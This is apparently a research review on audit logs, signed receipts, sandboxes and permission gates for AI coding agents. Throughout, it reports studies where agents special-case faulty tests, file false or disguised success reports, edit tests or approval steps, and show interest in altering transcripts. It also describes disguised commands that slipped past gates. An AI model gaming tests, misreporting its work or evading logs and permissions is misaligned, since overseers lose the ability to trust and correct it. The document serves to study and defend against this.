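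Zhou's system has this kind of dependency on its policy file. Once it finds the file, it blocks actions if the policy is invalid or it can't write to the log. If it finds no policy file, its checks stay inactive. The policy file therefore needs the same protection as the log.

The problem is harder when agents maintain their own harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. Each change might look minor on its own. If the harness produces the record of its settings, an agent that can turn off the approval step could leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording each change where it takes effect, outside the agent's reach, and comparing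 the record with settings observed independently.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a review of self-modifying harnesses, proposes the simpler rule that such a harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. It also warns that a few malicious training tasks can lead an agent to write permanent rules that disable security checks in later, unrelated jobs. An inspection limited to the current session could miss where those rules came from.

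### Altered, omitted and never-generated entries

A log can be wrong about past events in three ways, and they need different remedies. An *altered* entry was correct when the record-keeper wrote it, but somebody changed it later. An *omitted* entry is missing although the record-keeper, or the software reporting to it, should have recorded the event and had the information to do so. A *never-generated* entry is missing because nobody wrote code to record that kind of event.

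| Fault | Billing example | Would a signed hash chain reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Somebody changes "1 failed" to "0 failed" in a stored entry | Yes, if the signing key and a copy of the head are out of reach |
| Omitted | The harness receives a failed result but doesn't pass it on | No |
| Never generated | The agent runs the tests through a command that the harness doesn't log | No |

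Entries can be missing from a record without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that they ran unmodified. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate log.

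Better program design can prevent some of these gaps. *AgentCap* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, notes that a single missing logging call can leave a decision unrecorded. Its software creates each decision and the matching log entry in the same branch of code, so a developer can't add one and forget the other. An action that bypasses the permission system still leaves no entry.

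### Why a signature cannot reveal a missing receipt

The proof in *Auditable Claims* compares two possible histories with identical records. Suppose the company claims that its agent never wrote to the customer database. In both histories, the agent edited the source code twice and the log contains both edits. In the second, the agent also wrote to the database, but that write never reached the log.

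The signed log is the same in both histories, so an auditor who sees nothing else has to reach the same verdict on both. Since the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the only sound verdict is that the log isn't enough to decide it. More signatures, a hash chain or a published head wouldn't help, because they would cover the same two entries.

One authenticated record of a forbidden write is enough to disprove the company's claim, but to confirm it, the auditor needs evidence that would have shown any such write. In a constructed example from the same paper, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. The mismatch alone doesn't establish whether the agent bypassed the log, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

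Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions. If the harness numbers each tool call before running it, a log with entries 1, 2 and 4 is missing entry 3. The agent must not be able to reassign the numbers, and the auditor needs to know the last number to detect a truncated log. This method can't detect a tool call that never received a number, because the call leaves no gap in the sequence.

Matching against an independent record can reveal both entries that were omitted and entries that were never generated. If the build service counted 12 test runs and the company holds 11 receipts, one receipt is missing. Matching individual entries is better than comparing totals, because one missing entry and one invented entry would leave the total unchanged.

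Dai and colleagues tested this with a log kept outside the harness. It recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. They checked the harness's record against this log for missing events and for entries with no matching event. Using rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 changes that the researchers had planted. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it did find the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. On an earlier set of runs, an AI examiner given only the harness's record detected 49% of the planted changes.

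The outside log had limits too. It captured the exit code of a run's last command but not the output text, so it could miss a change to that text. It also needed its own protection. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers audited, only the harness wrote the record, so a company would have to add an outside log itself. Sello's receipts could supply part of that log, but only for actions that involve an outside service.

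*Storing the entry before acting* turns a logging failure into a refused action. Zhou's system, CATP, does this for Claude Code and Codex:

1. The agent requests a tool call, and the harness passes the request to CATP before running it.
2. CATP checks the request against the policy and hashes both the policy and the request.
3. It writes the decision to the log and waits until the data is safely on disk.
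4. Only then does it tell the harness to go ahead. If the write fails, it blocks the call.

In Zhou's tests, CATP blocked the action, as intended, when the log files were made read-only. Twenty simultaneous requests produced one log with all 20 entries. The checks and disk writes added a median of 85 milliseconds per call, or about 43 seconds for a job with 500 calls.

Like the "allow" receipts in Farley's draft, an entry stored in advance proves only that CATP gave permission, so the company needs a second entry for the result. A permission entry with no matching result entry is a reason to investigate. However, the result may not always get recorded. In Zhou's one test of an allowed file edit in Codex, the edit went ahead but Codex sent no notice afterwards.

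The recorded action may also differ from the one that ran. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, independent investigators found false tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, according to Gertler and colleagues. This was all on a small scale, and the investigators did not establish that any agent had succeeded in changing earlier entries.

### The trusted base and the signing key

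Each of these remedies relies on some component to report honestly. CATP issues signed receipts that an auditor can check offline, but Zhou acknowledges that a receipt can't prove that the host machine was honest. The harness has to send every request to CATP and block the ones CATP refuses. The operating system has to run CATP's code as written and keep the signing key away from the agent.

Key custody means control over who can use a signing key, which takes more than preventing copies. A company can keep the key in a hardware device that never releases it, but an intruder who controls the host may still be able to make the device sign a false receipt. Moving the key to another machine helps only if that machine can check what happened without relying on the host. If it signs whatever the host sends, whoever controls the host still controls what the receipts contain.

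Someone with access to the key can also sign a receipt that contradicts the log. Zhou created such receipts to test CATP's checker. An early version of the checker accepted receipts whose decision, tool name or time differed from the corresponding log entry. It verified the signature and the log separately but did not compare every detail of the receipt with its entry. A corrected version rejected the same receipts.

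Some information may be lost before anything is signed. CATP first converts each tool call into a standard format, and its software for Codex converted two commands that would have produced different output into the same text. Their hashes were therefore identical, so an auditor checking a receipt later could not tell which command the agent had requested.

A formal proof can make the trusted base smaller and easier to list. *Agenra* (2026) describes a permission checker with properties proved in Lean. It lists the components that users still have to trust, including the Python code that carries requests to the checker, the declarations of where data came from, and the behaviour of outside tools. The checker can establish that a reviewer approved an action, but not that the approval was right.

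Adding witnesses reduces the need to trust any single component, provided the witnesses are independent. If two witnesses each have a 1% chance of confirming a false record and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both confirm it is 0.01%. If one administrator controls both, that chance may still be 1%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test, run by the institute, in which an agent created fake online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Auditors therefore need to know who controls each witness before counting them separately.

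### What would settle the question for one system

No general argument can show whether a particular company's agent has an unrecorded way to write. The company needs a list of every write path, and a proof or test for each. For the billing agent, the list might begin like this:

| Write path | Evidence that the company controls it |
|---|---|
| The harness's file-editing tools | Attempts to write to each protected file fail |
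| Commands and programs the agent starts | The same attempts fail from those programs, because the operating system applies the rule to them too |
| Network services | Connections fail unless they go through the gate |
| Other programs with more rights than the agent | A review shows that the agent can't choose which files they write to |
| Settings and libraries the record-keeper uses | Their hashes match approved versions before each official run, and the agent can't change them during it |

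Software can help draw up the list. *AgentCap* analyses a whole policy before deployment and reports what the policy allows, using the same rules it later enforces. But this analysis can't find a path that the people who wrote the policy overlooked and the software doesn't control, so somebody also has to examine the machine itself.

The company then needs to measure how many events go missing. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines an action coverage rate, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. The paper separately measures whether the entries contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened. A log that shows a database query was run but omits the text of the query scores well on coverage and badly on detail.

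To measure coverage, the company can carry out a known set of actions and count how many reach the log. If all *n* actions appear, and future actions resemble the test actions, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of missing events is below about 3/*n*. If a test of 3,000 actions finds none missing, the limit is 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls per job would leave one event unrecorded every two jobs on average.

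The measured rate applies to ordinary gaps, such as SWE-agent's dropped replies. It is much less informative about an agent that looks for an unrecorded path, because that agent won't choose its actions the way the testers did. Against such an agent, the company has to rely on the list of write paths and the evidence for each. It also has to repeat the work when it updates the harness, the test program or a package, since any of these updates can open a new path.

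## Dispute: do agents fake evidence, and does a record deter them?

Closing every write path takes a lot of work, and its value depends on how often agents would use one to falsify evidence. If they rarely would, a company might do better to spend the effort on hidden tests. If knowing about a record deters them, one sentence in the instructions could prevent some of the falsification. Several experiments from the second half of 2026 bear on these questions, and their results vary a lot between models and set-ups.

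### Cheating when there is no honest way to pass

Ghosh used the short programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, where any pass on an altered task is a cheat. Each agent worked in the sandbox described earlier, where it could edit the visible tests and submit up to three times but could not reach the signer or the hidden tests. Ghosh committed to the hypotheses, analyses and spending limits before the runs they governed. The harness would not start a paid run if the prompts, rules or code no longer matched their registered hashes, which made it hard to change the rules after seeing results.

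Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Half of these tasks had tests that contradicted each other, so a single special case couldn't satisfy them, and no model passed any of those tasks. The other half each had one wrong expected answer, and Sonnet cheated on 43% of them.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used theories of human crime to study the same kind of cheating. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Five models did every task at three levels of pressure, with and without a notice about an auditor, for a total of 600 runs. The researchers later added Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi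 K3.

| Model | Ghosh: tasks with one wrong answer | Ozer and Nti: tasks with one wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 78 of 120 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Not tested | 83 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | Not tested | 83 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 103 of 120 |
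| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not tested | 120 of 120 |

Sonnet's two results suggest that cheating is not a fixed trait of a model. The studies used different problems and different instructions, and either difference could explain the gap.

Wording alone can greatly affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The instructions always forbade special-casing, but 7% of agents working alone in the first experiment cheated. In a later experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after also reading a sentence explaining that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents who didn't read it and had nothing from teammates to copy.

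Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 written dilemmas, and it never chose the shortcut, but it then cheated in 86% of its coding runs.

### What agents report after failing or cheating

Ghosh's runs ended as soon as a submission passed, so the agents had no report to write. Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned the special case in what they wrote while working, though mostly they wrote no visible text. Ghosh then asked each agent for a final report covering what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The agents admitted all 55 cheats, including Haiku's three.

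That question encourages candour, whereas Ozer and Nti's agents submitted a report as part of the job, without being prompted to mention problems. The original five models clearly explained the conflict in only 72 of their 264 cheats, though their reasoning shows that they nearly always knew about it. One task asked for a temperature converter, and the faulty test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol added a special case for that value and described it to the user as a "calibration expectation". Kimi cheated about as often as Qwen but explained itself clearly in 70 of 83 cases, while Gemini never gave a clear explanation.

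Direct questions don't always work either. When researchers at UK AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Asking a final question takes so little effort that it is worth doing, but a company can't count on the perfect record of Ghosh's three Claude models.

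An agent can also file a false report without cheating. An independent developer ran a browser agent 160 times, on four small tasks with two models, and compared each claim with the final state of the web page. The agent wrongly reported success in 91 runs and never reported a failure. In a separate condition, the developer cut off the login session halfway through the task, and one of the models reported this in 18 of 20 runs. The agents may have missed less obvious failures, so the 91 false reports are not evidence of deceit. The results come from one person's software and only eight combinations of task and model.

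*Multi-step SWE* (2026) found a similar problem in longer coding jobs, using a sample of 2,157 final reports. Agents gave a clean report, meaning one that claimed completion and named no shortcoming, after 52% of failed steps and 73% of passed steps. A clean report is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely after a passed step as after a failed one, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 58%. Models differed widely here too. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a clean report after 26% of its failed steps and Grok 4.7 after 82%.

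The problem also occurs in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of episodes of misaligned behaviour.

### What the protected record added

If agents' reports are unreliable, somebody has to check what the agents did. Ghosh compared two ways of checking on the 55 cheats. Fixed rules caught 27 by searching the protected record for signs such as edited test files, network attempts and values copied from the tests into the solution. An AI judge, running Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55. The rules missed special-case code that didn't repeat the test's exact values, such as code that returned 0 whenever one input was 0.

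The judge did just as well when it read only the final report, but this was a weak test because every report admitted the cheat. A harder test used 140 scripted cheats, some disguised with encoded text or a false note calling the change an honest fix. With the full record, the judge caught all of them and raised no false alarms on 20 honest decoys. These results don't show that it could catch a capable model trying to mislead it, and the judge comes from the same model family as the agents it judged.

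The record itself contributed less and in a different way, by revealing temporary edits to tests. In three runs, Sonnet disabled the faulty check in the test file, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next step. The final files showed no trace of this, so comparing the code before and after would have missed it. An agent could have an innocent reason for doing this, such as finding out whether the other tests passed, but one of the three runs ended in a cheat. Ghosh had at first written that no cheat involved an edited test, which was true only of the final files.

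In a later set of 40 runs, the operating system's counters recorded two network packets that appeared in no transcript. They probably came from a software tool checking for updates. The signed log also preserved the five early claims of success that the agents later corrected.

A record of actions alone can make an agent look dishonest when it wasn't. In a pilot with a small Qwen model, a label based only on actions marked nine runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report. To judge whether an agent lied, the company needs the agent's statement as well as the protected record.

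### Do agents tamper with the record?

In Ghosh's last experiment, Sonnet could edit its own transcript as well as the report and test logs it had to produce. In half of the 40 runs, Ghosh told the agent that a reviewer would read all three, and named the transcript file. Sonnet never altered the transcript.

With 40 runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 8.8%. If agents tampered at that rate, 40 runs would still show no tampering about 2.5% of the time.

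The result is less reassuring than even this figure suggests. No command in any run mentioned the transcript's folder, and only one listed hidden files, so Ghosh concluded that Sonnet "did not look, rather than looked and refrained". Sonnet also had little to hide, because it cheated in only one of the 40 runs. That is far below its usual rate on such tasks, possibly because the demand for a report and logs worked as a warning. One case is too few to estimate how often agents that cheat also cover it up.

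Ghosh had planned to run a larger study if at least one agent tampered or at least three made false claims of success. The scoring program found no tampering and two false claims, so the registered decision was to stop. Ghosh then found two faults in the program, and the corrected version counted five false claims, enough to meet the threshold for the larger study. Ghosh reports both outcomes and treats the registered one as the result.

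Agents in other settings have shown more interest in their records. According to Ozer and Nti, the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the 44 incidents METR had documented included fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks. The Hugging Face agents had far more time and autonomy than Sonnet did on a one-function puzzle, and they expected a check on how they had obtained their answers.

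Apart from the pilot with a small Qwen model, Ghosh tested only one company's models, on one kind of task and with their reasoning hidden. Ghosh also built Tracekit, the logging tool that signed the records, and so has an interest in showing that such records are useful. But the paper also reports results unfavorable to the tool, including that the judge clearly outperformed rules that read Tracekit's logs.

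### Telling the agent about the record

The largest effect in Ghosh's study came from adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions. Ghosh ran the same 60 tasks with four different sentences:

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to look for cheating | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 of 60 |
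| "This session is recorded." | 6 of 60 |
| An instruction not to special-case tests | 1 of 60 |

None of the sentences noticeably reduced Sonnet's success at honest work. It solved 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered tasks with each sentence and 29 without any, but a test with so few tasks could detect only a large loss.

In the billing example, this would lower *a*, the chance that a wrong fix passes an honest run of the tests. If the agent special-cased its failures as often as Sonnet did, and half of its fixes were real, a fix that passed would have a 72% chance of being real with no added sentence, 90% with the sentence about recording, and 98% with the instruction not to special-case.

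A notice about recording might only move cheating to wherever the agent thinks it isn't recorded. To test this, Ghosh gave Sonnet the notice and a second command tool, falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 with the notice alone and 24 in a fresh run with neither. It used the second tool in 7 runs, mostly for rough work, and wrote none of the four cheats with it.

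That rules out a full return to the original level of cheating, but the study had only a 41% chance of detecting a return half that size. The private tool also did little to hide cheating, since a special case ends up in the submitted code however the agent writes it. Agents might be more tempted to use an unrecorded channel for an act that leaves no trace in the finished work, such as looking up the answer.

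Other models respond less. Ozer and Nti told half of their agents that a human auditor would review every file change. Across the five registered models, the notice cut the odds of cheating by 40%, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75%, while the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen barely changed. Of the two models added later, Kimi cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the notice and 26 of 60 with it, and Gemini cheated in every run with or without it.

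A follow-up study, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), put 1,260 agents into teams with a shared chat and told them not to discuss their tasks there. Telling half of the teams that an auditor would read the chat raised the share of agents that broke the rule from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the forbidden messages pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report to. A company might welcome reports of broken tests, but the prospect of an audit did not deter agents from breaking the rule.

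### When other agents read the record

A log can also encourage cheating if the supervised agents learn from it. Vaid placed agents in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' code and marked each submission as accepted or rejected. The labels came from an automatic check that accepted anything that passed the visible tests, including cheats. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the file held only honest work.

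Changing the label on the same cheat changed how many agents copied it. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Rejecting cheats from the start worked better, but some agents still cheated. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the file went on to cheat. Even when a cheat is rejected, the next agent can still see code that passes the faulty test.

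Cheating can carry over to new problems within a conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems, even with an empty file, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' code, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

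Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Ozer and colleagues found something similar when a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated. Neither Claude model they tested ever followed its example, while DeepSeek's cheating rate rose from 78% to 98%. When the teammate instead announced that it had reported the problem honestly, DeepSeek's rate fell to 45%.

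For a company with many coding agents, this is a reason to restrict who can read the log as well as who can write to it. Auditors need to see failed attempts at cheating, but other agents don't. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only once it has passed hidden tests.

### Three explanations of deterrence

A notice could work because the agent expects someone to catch it, because the notice reminds it of a rule, or because the notice makes the job look like a test. If the agent behaves well because it expects to be caught, the company needs audits that the agent finds credible. If a reminder is enough, the company can state the rule and keep its logs for other purposes. If the agent behaves well because it thinks it is in a test, the benefit may disappear in real work.

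The strongest evidence that expected detection deters agents comes from a setting without code. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models each acted as a purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the requirement but no penalty. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine.

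Gemini chose as the economic model of audits predicts for an agent that weighs the gain against the expected penalty. Its choices also show that announcing a weak audit can be worse than announcing none. But several other models followed the rule almost regardless of the penalty. The likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Each combination also had at most 25 usable trials.

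Expected detection explains the coding results less well. Ghosh's most effective sentence mentioned no observer, and a bare statement about recording worked as well as a promise that a person would review the work. In Ozer and Nti's study, the auditor notice raised the share of cheating runs in which the model reasoned about detection from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen, but neither model cheated noticeably less. In one run, Qwen edited the test and reasoned that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary".

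More of these findings fit the explanation that agents cheat less when reminded of the rule. When Ozer and Nti told agents that the written specification took priority over the tests, cheating fell to zero in 280 runs across seven models, five of which had cheated heavily before. But they also told agents that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome, so the change removed the disadvantage of being honest as well as clarifying the rule. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest teammate sent one chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second message.

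But all of Vaid's agents already had the rule in their instructions, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat broke it. Agents can evidently become less likely to follow a rule when they see signs that nobody applies it. Even a strong warning was much less effective once a cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents that read the warning in that case still cheated.

The third explanation is the hardest to check. Ghosh's agents remarked that a task looked like a test in 1 of 570 runs without a notice and in none of 360 with the notice about an AI reviewer. Since the models' reasoning was hidden and they wrote little else, these counts are very weak evidence about whether they suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that simple classifiers could use it to tell test prompts from ordinary ones.

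A model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. In another, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. That technique could be used to check whether notices work because they make a job look like a test.

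### An experiment to separate them

Ghosh acknowledges that the existing data cannot distinguish a reminder from expected detection. An experiment could do so by changing one element at a time while keeping the tasks and the rest of the instructions the same. The explanations make different predictions:

| Change | If expected detection matters | If a reminder of the rule matters | If recognition of a test matters |
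|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stated chance of an audit from 1% to 50%, in otherwise identical wording | Cheating falls | No change | No change |
| State the rule and add that nobody will review the work | No change | Cheating falls | No change, unless the wording looks like a test |
| Announce a review of something irrelevant, such as the spelling in comments | No change | Little change | Cheating falls if any mention of a reviewer suggests a test |
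| Keep a notice that works, but suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test | The notice still works | The notice still works | The notice stops working |

More than one explanation may hold, and which ones hold may differ between models, so the experiment should include models from several developers. It should also include ordinary jobs that agents can complete honestly. The fourth change requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can test it only on open-weight models.

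The experiment would have to be larger than Ghosh's comparisons. It would need about 200 separate runs for each version of the instructions to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a cheating rate of 20% from one of 10%. That is affordable at Ghosh's costs, which came to $318 for the whole project.

In some of the runs, researchers should tell the agent that the record of its work is in a folder it can edit. Ozer and Nti proposed a test with a writable log, since the agents in their own study could not alter their logs. If the agent avoids cheating because it expects to be caught, making the record editable should lead to more cheating and to attempts at tampering. If it avoids cheating because of the rule, an editable record should have little effect on either. The test needs a model that cheats often, so that many runs give it something to hide. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of Ozer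 and Nti's runs, and at that rate 100 runs would produce about 86 cheats. If the agent tampered after none of them, the researchers could be 95% confident that it covers up fewer than about 3.5% of its cheats under those conditions.

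## Dispute: what do write restrictions cost, and who requires them?

Sonnet never altered its editable transcript in Ghosh's 40 runs. A company that expects the same of its own agent may question the need to restrict what the agent can write. With broad permissions, an agent can install a package or repair a test without waiting for anyone, and the company has fewer programs to build and maintain. Supporters of narrow permissions reply that one bad write can wipe a database or make a test result worthless, and that most jobs need write access to only a few places.

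Write restrictions don't have to interrupt anyone, though much of this dispute is about interruptions. A sandbox can let the agent write freely within set limits and automatically refuse everything else. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this approach cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. It is safe only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

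Speed is a weak objection too, since most of the loggers described earlier add only milliseconds to a tool call. A more serious objection is that restrictions can keep an agent from doing some of its work. CaMeL, for example, is somewhat less useful because of its security measures.

### Four roles and 313 test cases

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured both the protection and the lost work in a system with four roles:

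- The *planner* drafts an action.
- The *policy gate* allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers, it refuses.
- The *executor* checks the approval again and runs the action.
- The *auditor* reviews the ledger, an append-only log of decisions and results.

The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the ledger. An approval covers the exact bytes of the file that will run, and the agent can use it only once.

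Jing tested the system on 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. A disguised action might write a forbidden file path in an unusual format, or delete a file through Python instead of the usual command. The table covers the 117 disguised actions that could run.

| Protection | Disguised attacks that got through | Normal tasks refused |
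|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| The four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

These rates hold if the agent approves its own request whenever the gate requires a decision. A careful human would probably stop more of the attacks.

Jing calculated from a model of the sandbox's behavior that it prevented 27 attacks that the four roles had let through. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The model had not predicted that any of these five would succeed, although the overall success rate was close to its prediction. One of the five deleted a file on another drive, outside the agent's folder, without triggering any refusal.

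Jing also tried instructions alone, telling three language models to require approval for dangerous actions. By the same counting rule, each model let through 53 to 59 of the 59 disguised attacks. The rule penalizes models that asked for confirmation, because it counts each request for confirmation as allowing the action.

The write restrictions led to 6 refused tasks out of 54. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of them, but it allowed writes to a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked, and Jing traces the lost work to this mismatch. A company could probably recover some of that work by making the gate's rules match the sandbox's.

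Delays depended on the size of the ledger. Finding a recent approval among 50,000 entries took 164 milliseconds until Jing made the search start with the newest entries, which cut the time to under one millisecond. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds.

The ledger was complete when actions ran one at a time, but it lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once. It lost 9.7% of entries with two programs, 21.9% with four and 31.3% with eight. Jing fixed this with a lock that lets only one program write at a time and makes that program wait until its entry is on disk. With the lock, no entries were lost in tests with up to eight programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

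The study also partly supports people who prefer simpler systems. The program had only 1,635 lines, yet Jing found four defects in it, all by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design. In an early version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. In two of seven tests, Jing swapped the file after approval and the replacement deleted a decoy. Another defect let the agent reuse an old approval.

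### When people stop reading the requests

Some restrictions need a person to approve or deny requests, and too many requests can lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it also allows any code hidden in the script to run.

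Users who turn on automatic approval may still pay attention to what the agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned it on more often than other users did, and also interrupted the agent more often.

A system could ask for approval less often by learning from past approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. They also recommend letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, after a developer refuses a command to delete a log, the agent may soon ask to run a different command that does the same thing.

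Rules set in advance did worse in a controlled study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on automatic review by a model, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

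The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that approved each action, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules, people had approved 133.

Based on Yan's counts, the group with rules stopped about 40% of the overreach, and the group asked to approve every action stopped about 60%. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because the people with fewer prompts made worse decisions. Human approval was unreliable in both groups, although developers reviewing their own code might do better.

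In the billing example, the company can therefore save its developers' attention for the few decisions that need it. The agent writes freely in the source folder, and the system automatically blocks any write to the log. A prompt appears only when the agent tries to change a test or add a package. The prompt should show both the command and its effect, such as "changes the expected total from £10.45 to £10.46".

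### Permanent logs and personal data

Making a log impossible to alter also prevents anyone from removing a customer's details from it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits how long companies may keep personal data and often gives people a right to have it erased. When the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, it confirmed that data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act.

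The simplest remedy is to keep personal data out of the log, for example by testing the billing function on invented invoices. If a real invoice is needed, the log can store just its hash, as in aiAuthZ, while the invoice itself stays where the company can delete it.

A hash does not hide information that people can guess. Suppose the log contains the hash of a customer's date of birth. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone who can read the log can hash them all in under a second and see which one matches. Phone numbers and six-digit customer numbers have the same weakness. Deleting the original record does not help, because the hash remains in the log.

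To prevent this, the record-keeper can add a long random number *r* to the data before hashing it:

logged value = H(*r*, date of birth)

Each entry needs its own *r*. If *r* has 128 bits, someone who doesn't know it would have to try up to 2^128 values for each possible date, which isn't feasible. The company stores *r* with the invoice, away from the log, and deletes *r* and the invoice together. After that, nobody can use the logged value to check a guess. Lawyers may still have to decide whether that value counts as personal data.

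The company can also encrypt each customer's details in the log with a separate key, and destroy that key when it has to erase the details. If customers shared a key, erasing one person's details would make everyone's unreadable. Either method fails if a backup still contains the key or *r*.

Erasure also removes evidence, because an auditor can no longer read the invoice. The record-keeper should therefore store the test result in a separate entry, without customer details, so that it stays readable after the erasure.

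### Repairing a faulty test

The tests used to check an agent's work are sometimes wrong. Suppose company policy is to round £10.455 up to £10.46, but one billing test checks for £10.45. An agent with write access to the tests could fix this in seconds, but it could just as easily weaken a correct test.

The access rules for the billing fix already let the agent propose a correction for a developer to review. In full, the procedure is as follows:

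1. The agent writes the corrected test in a separate folder and cites the rounding rule.
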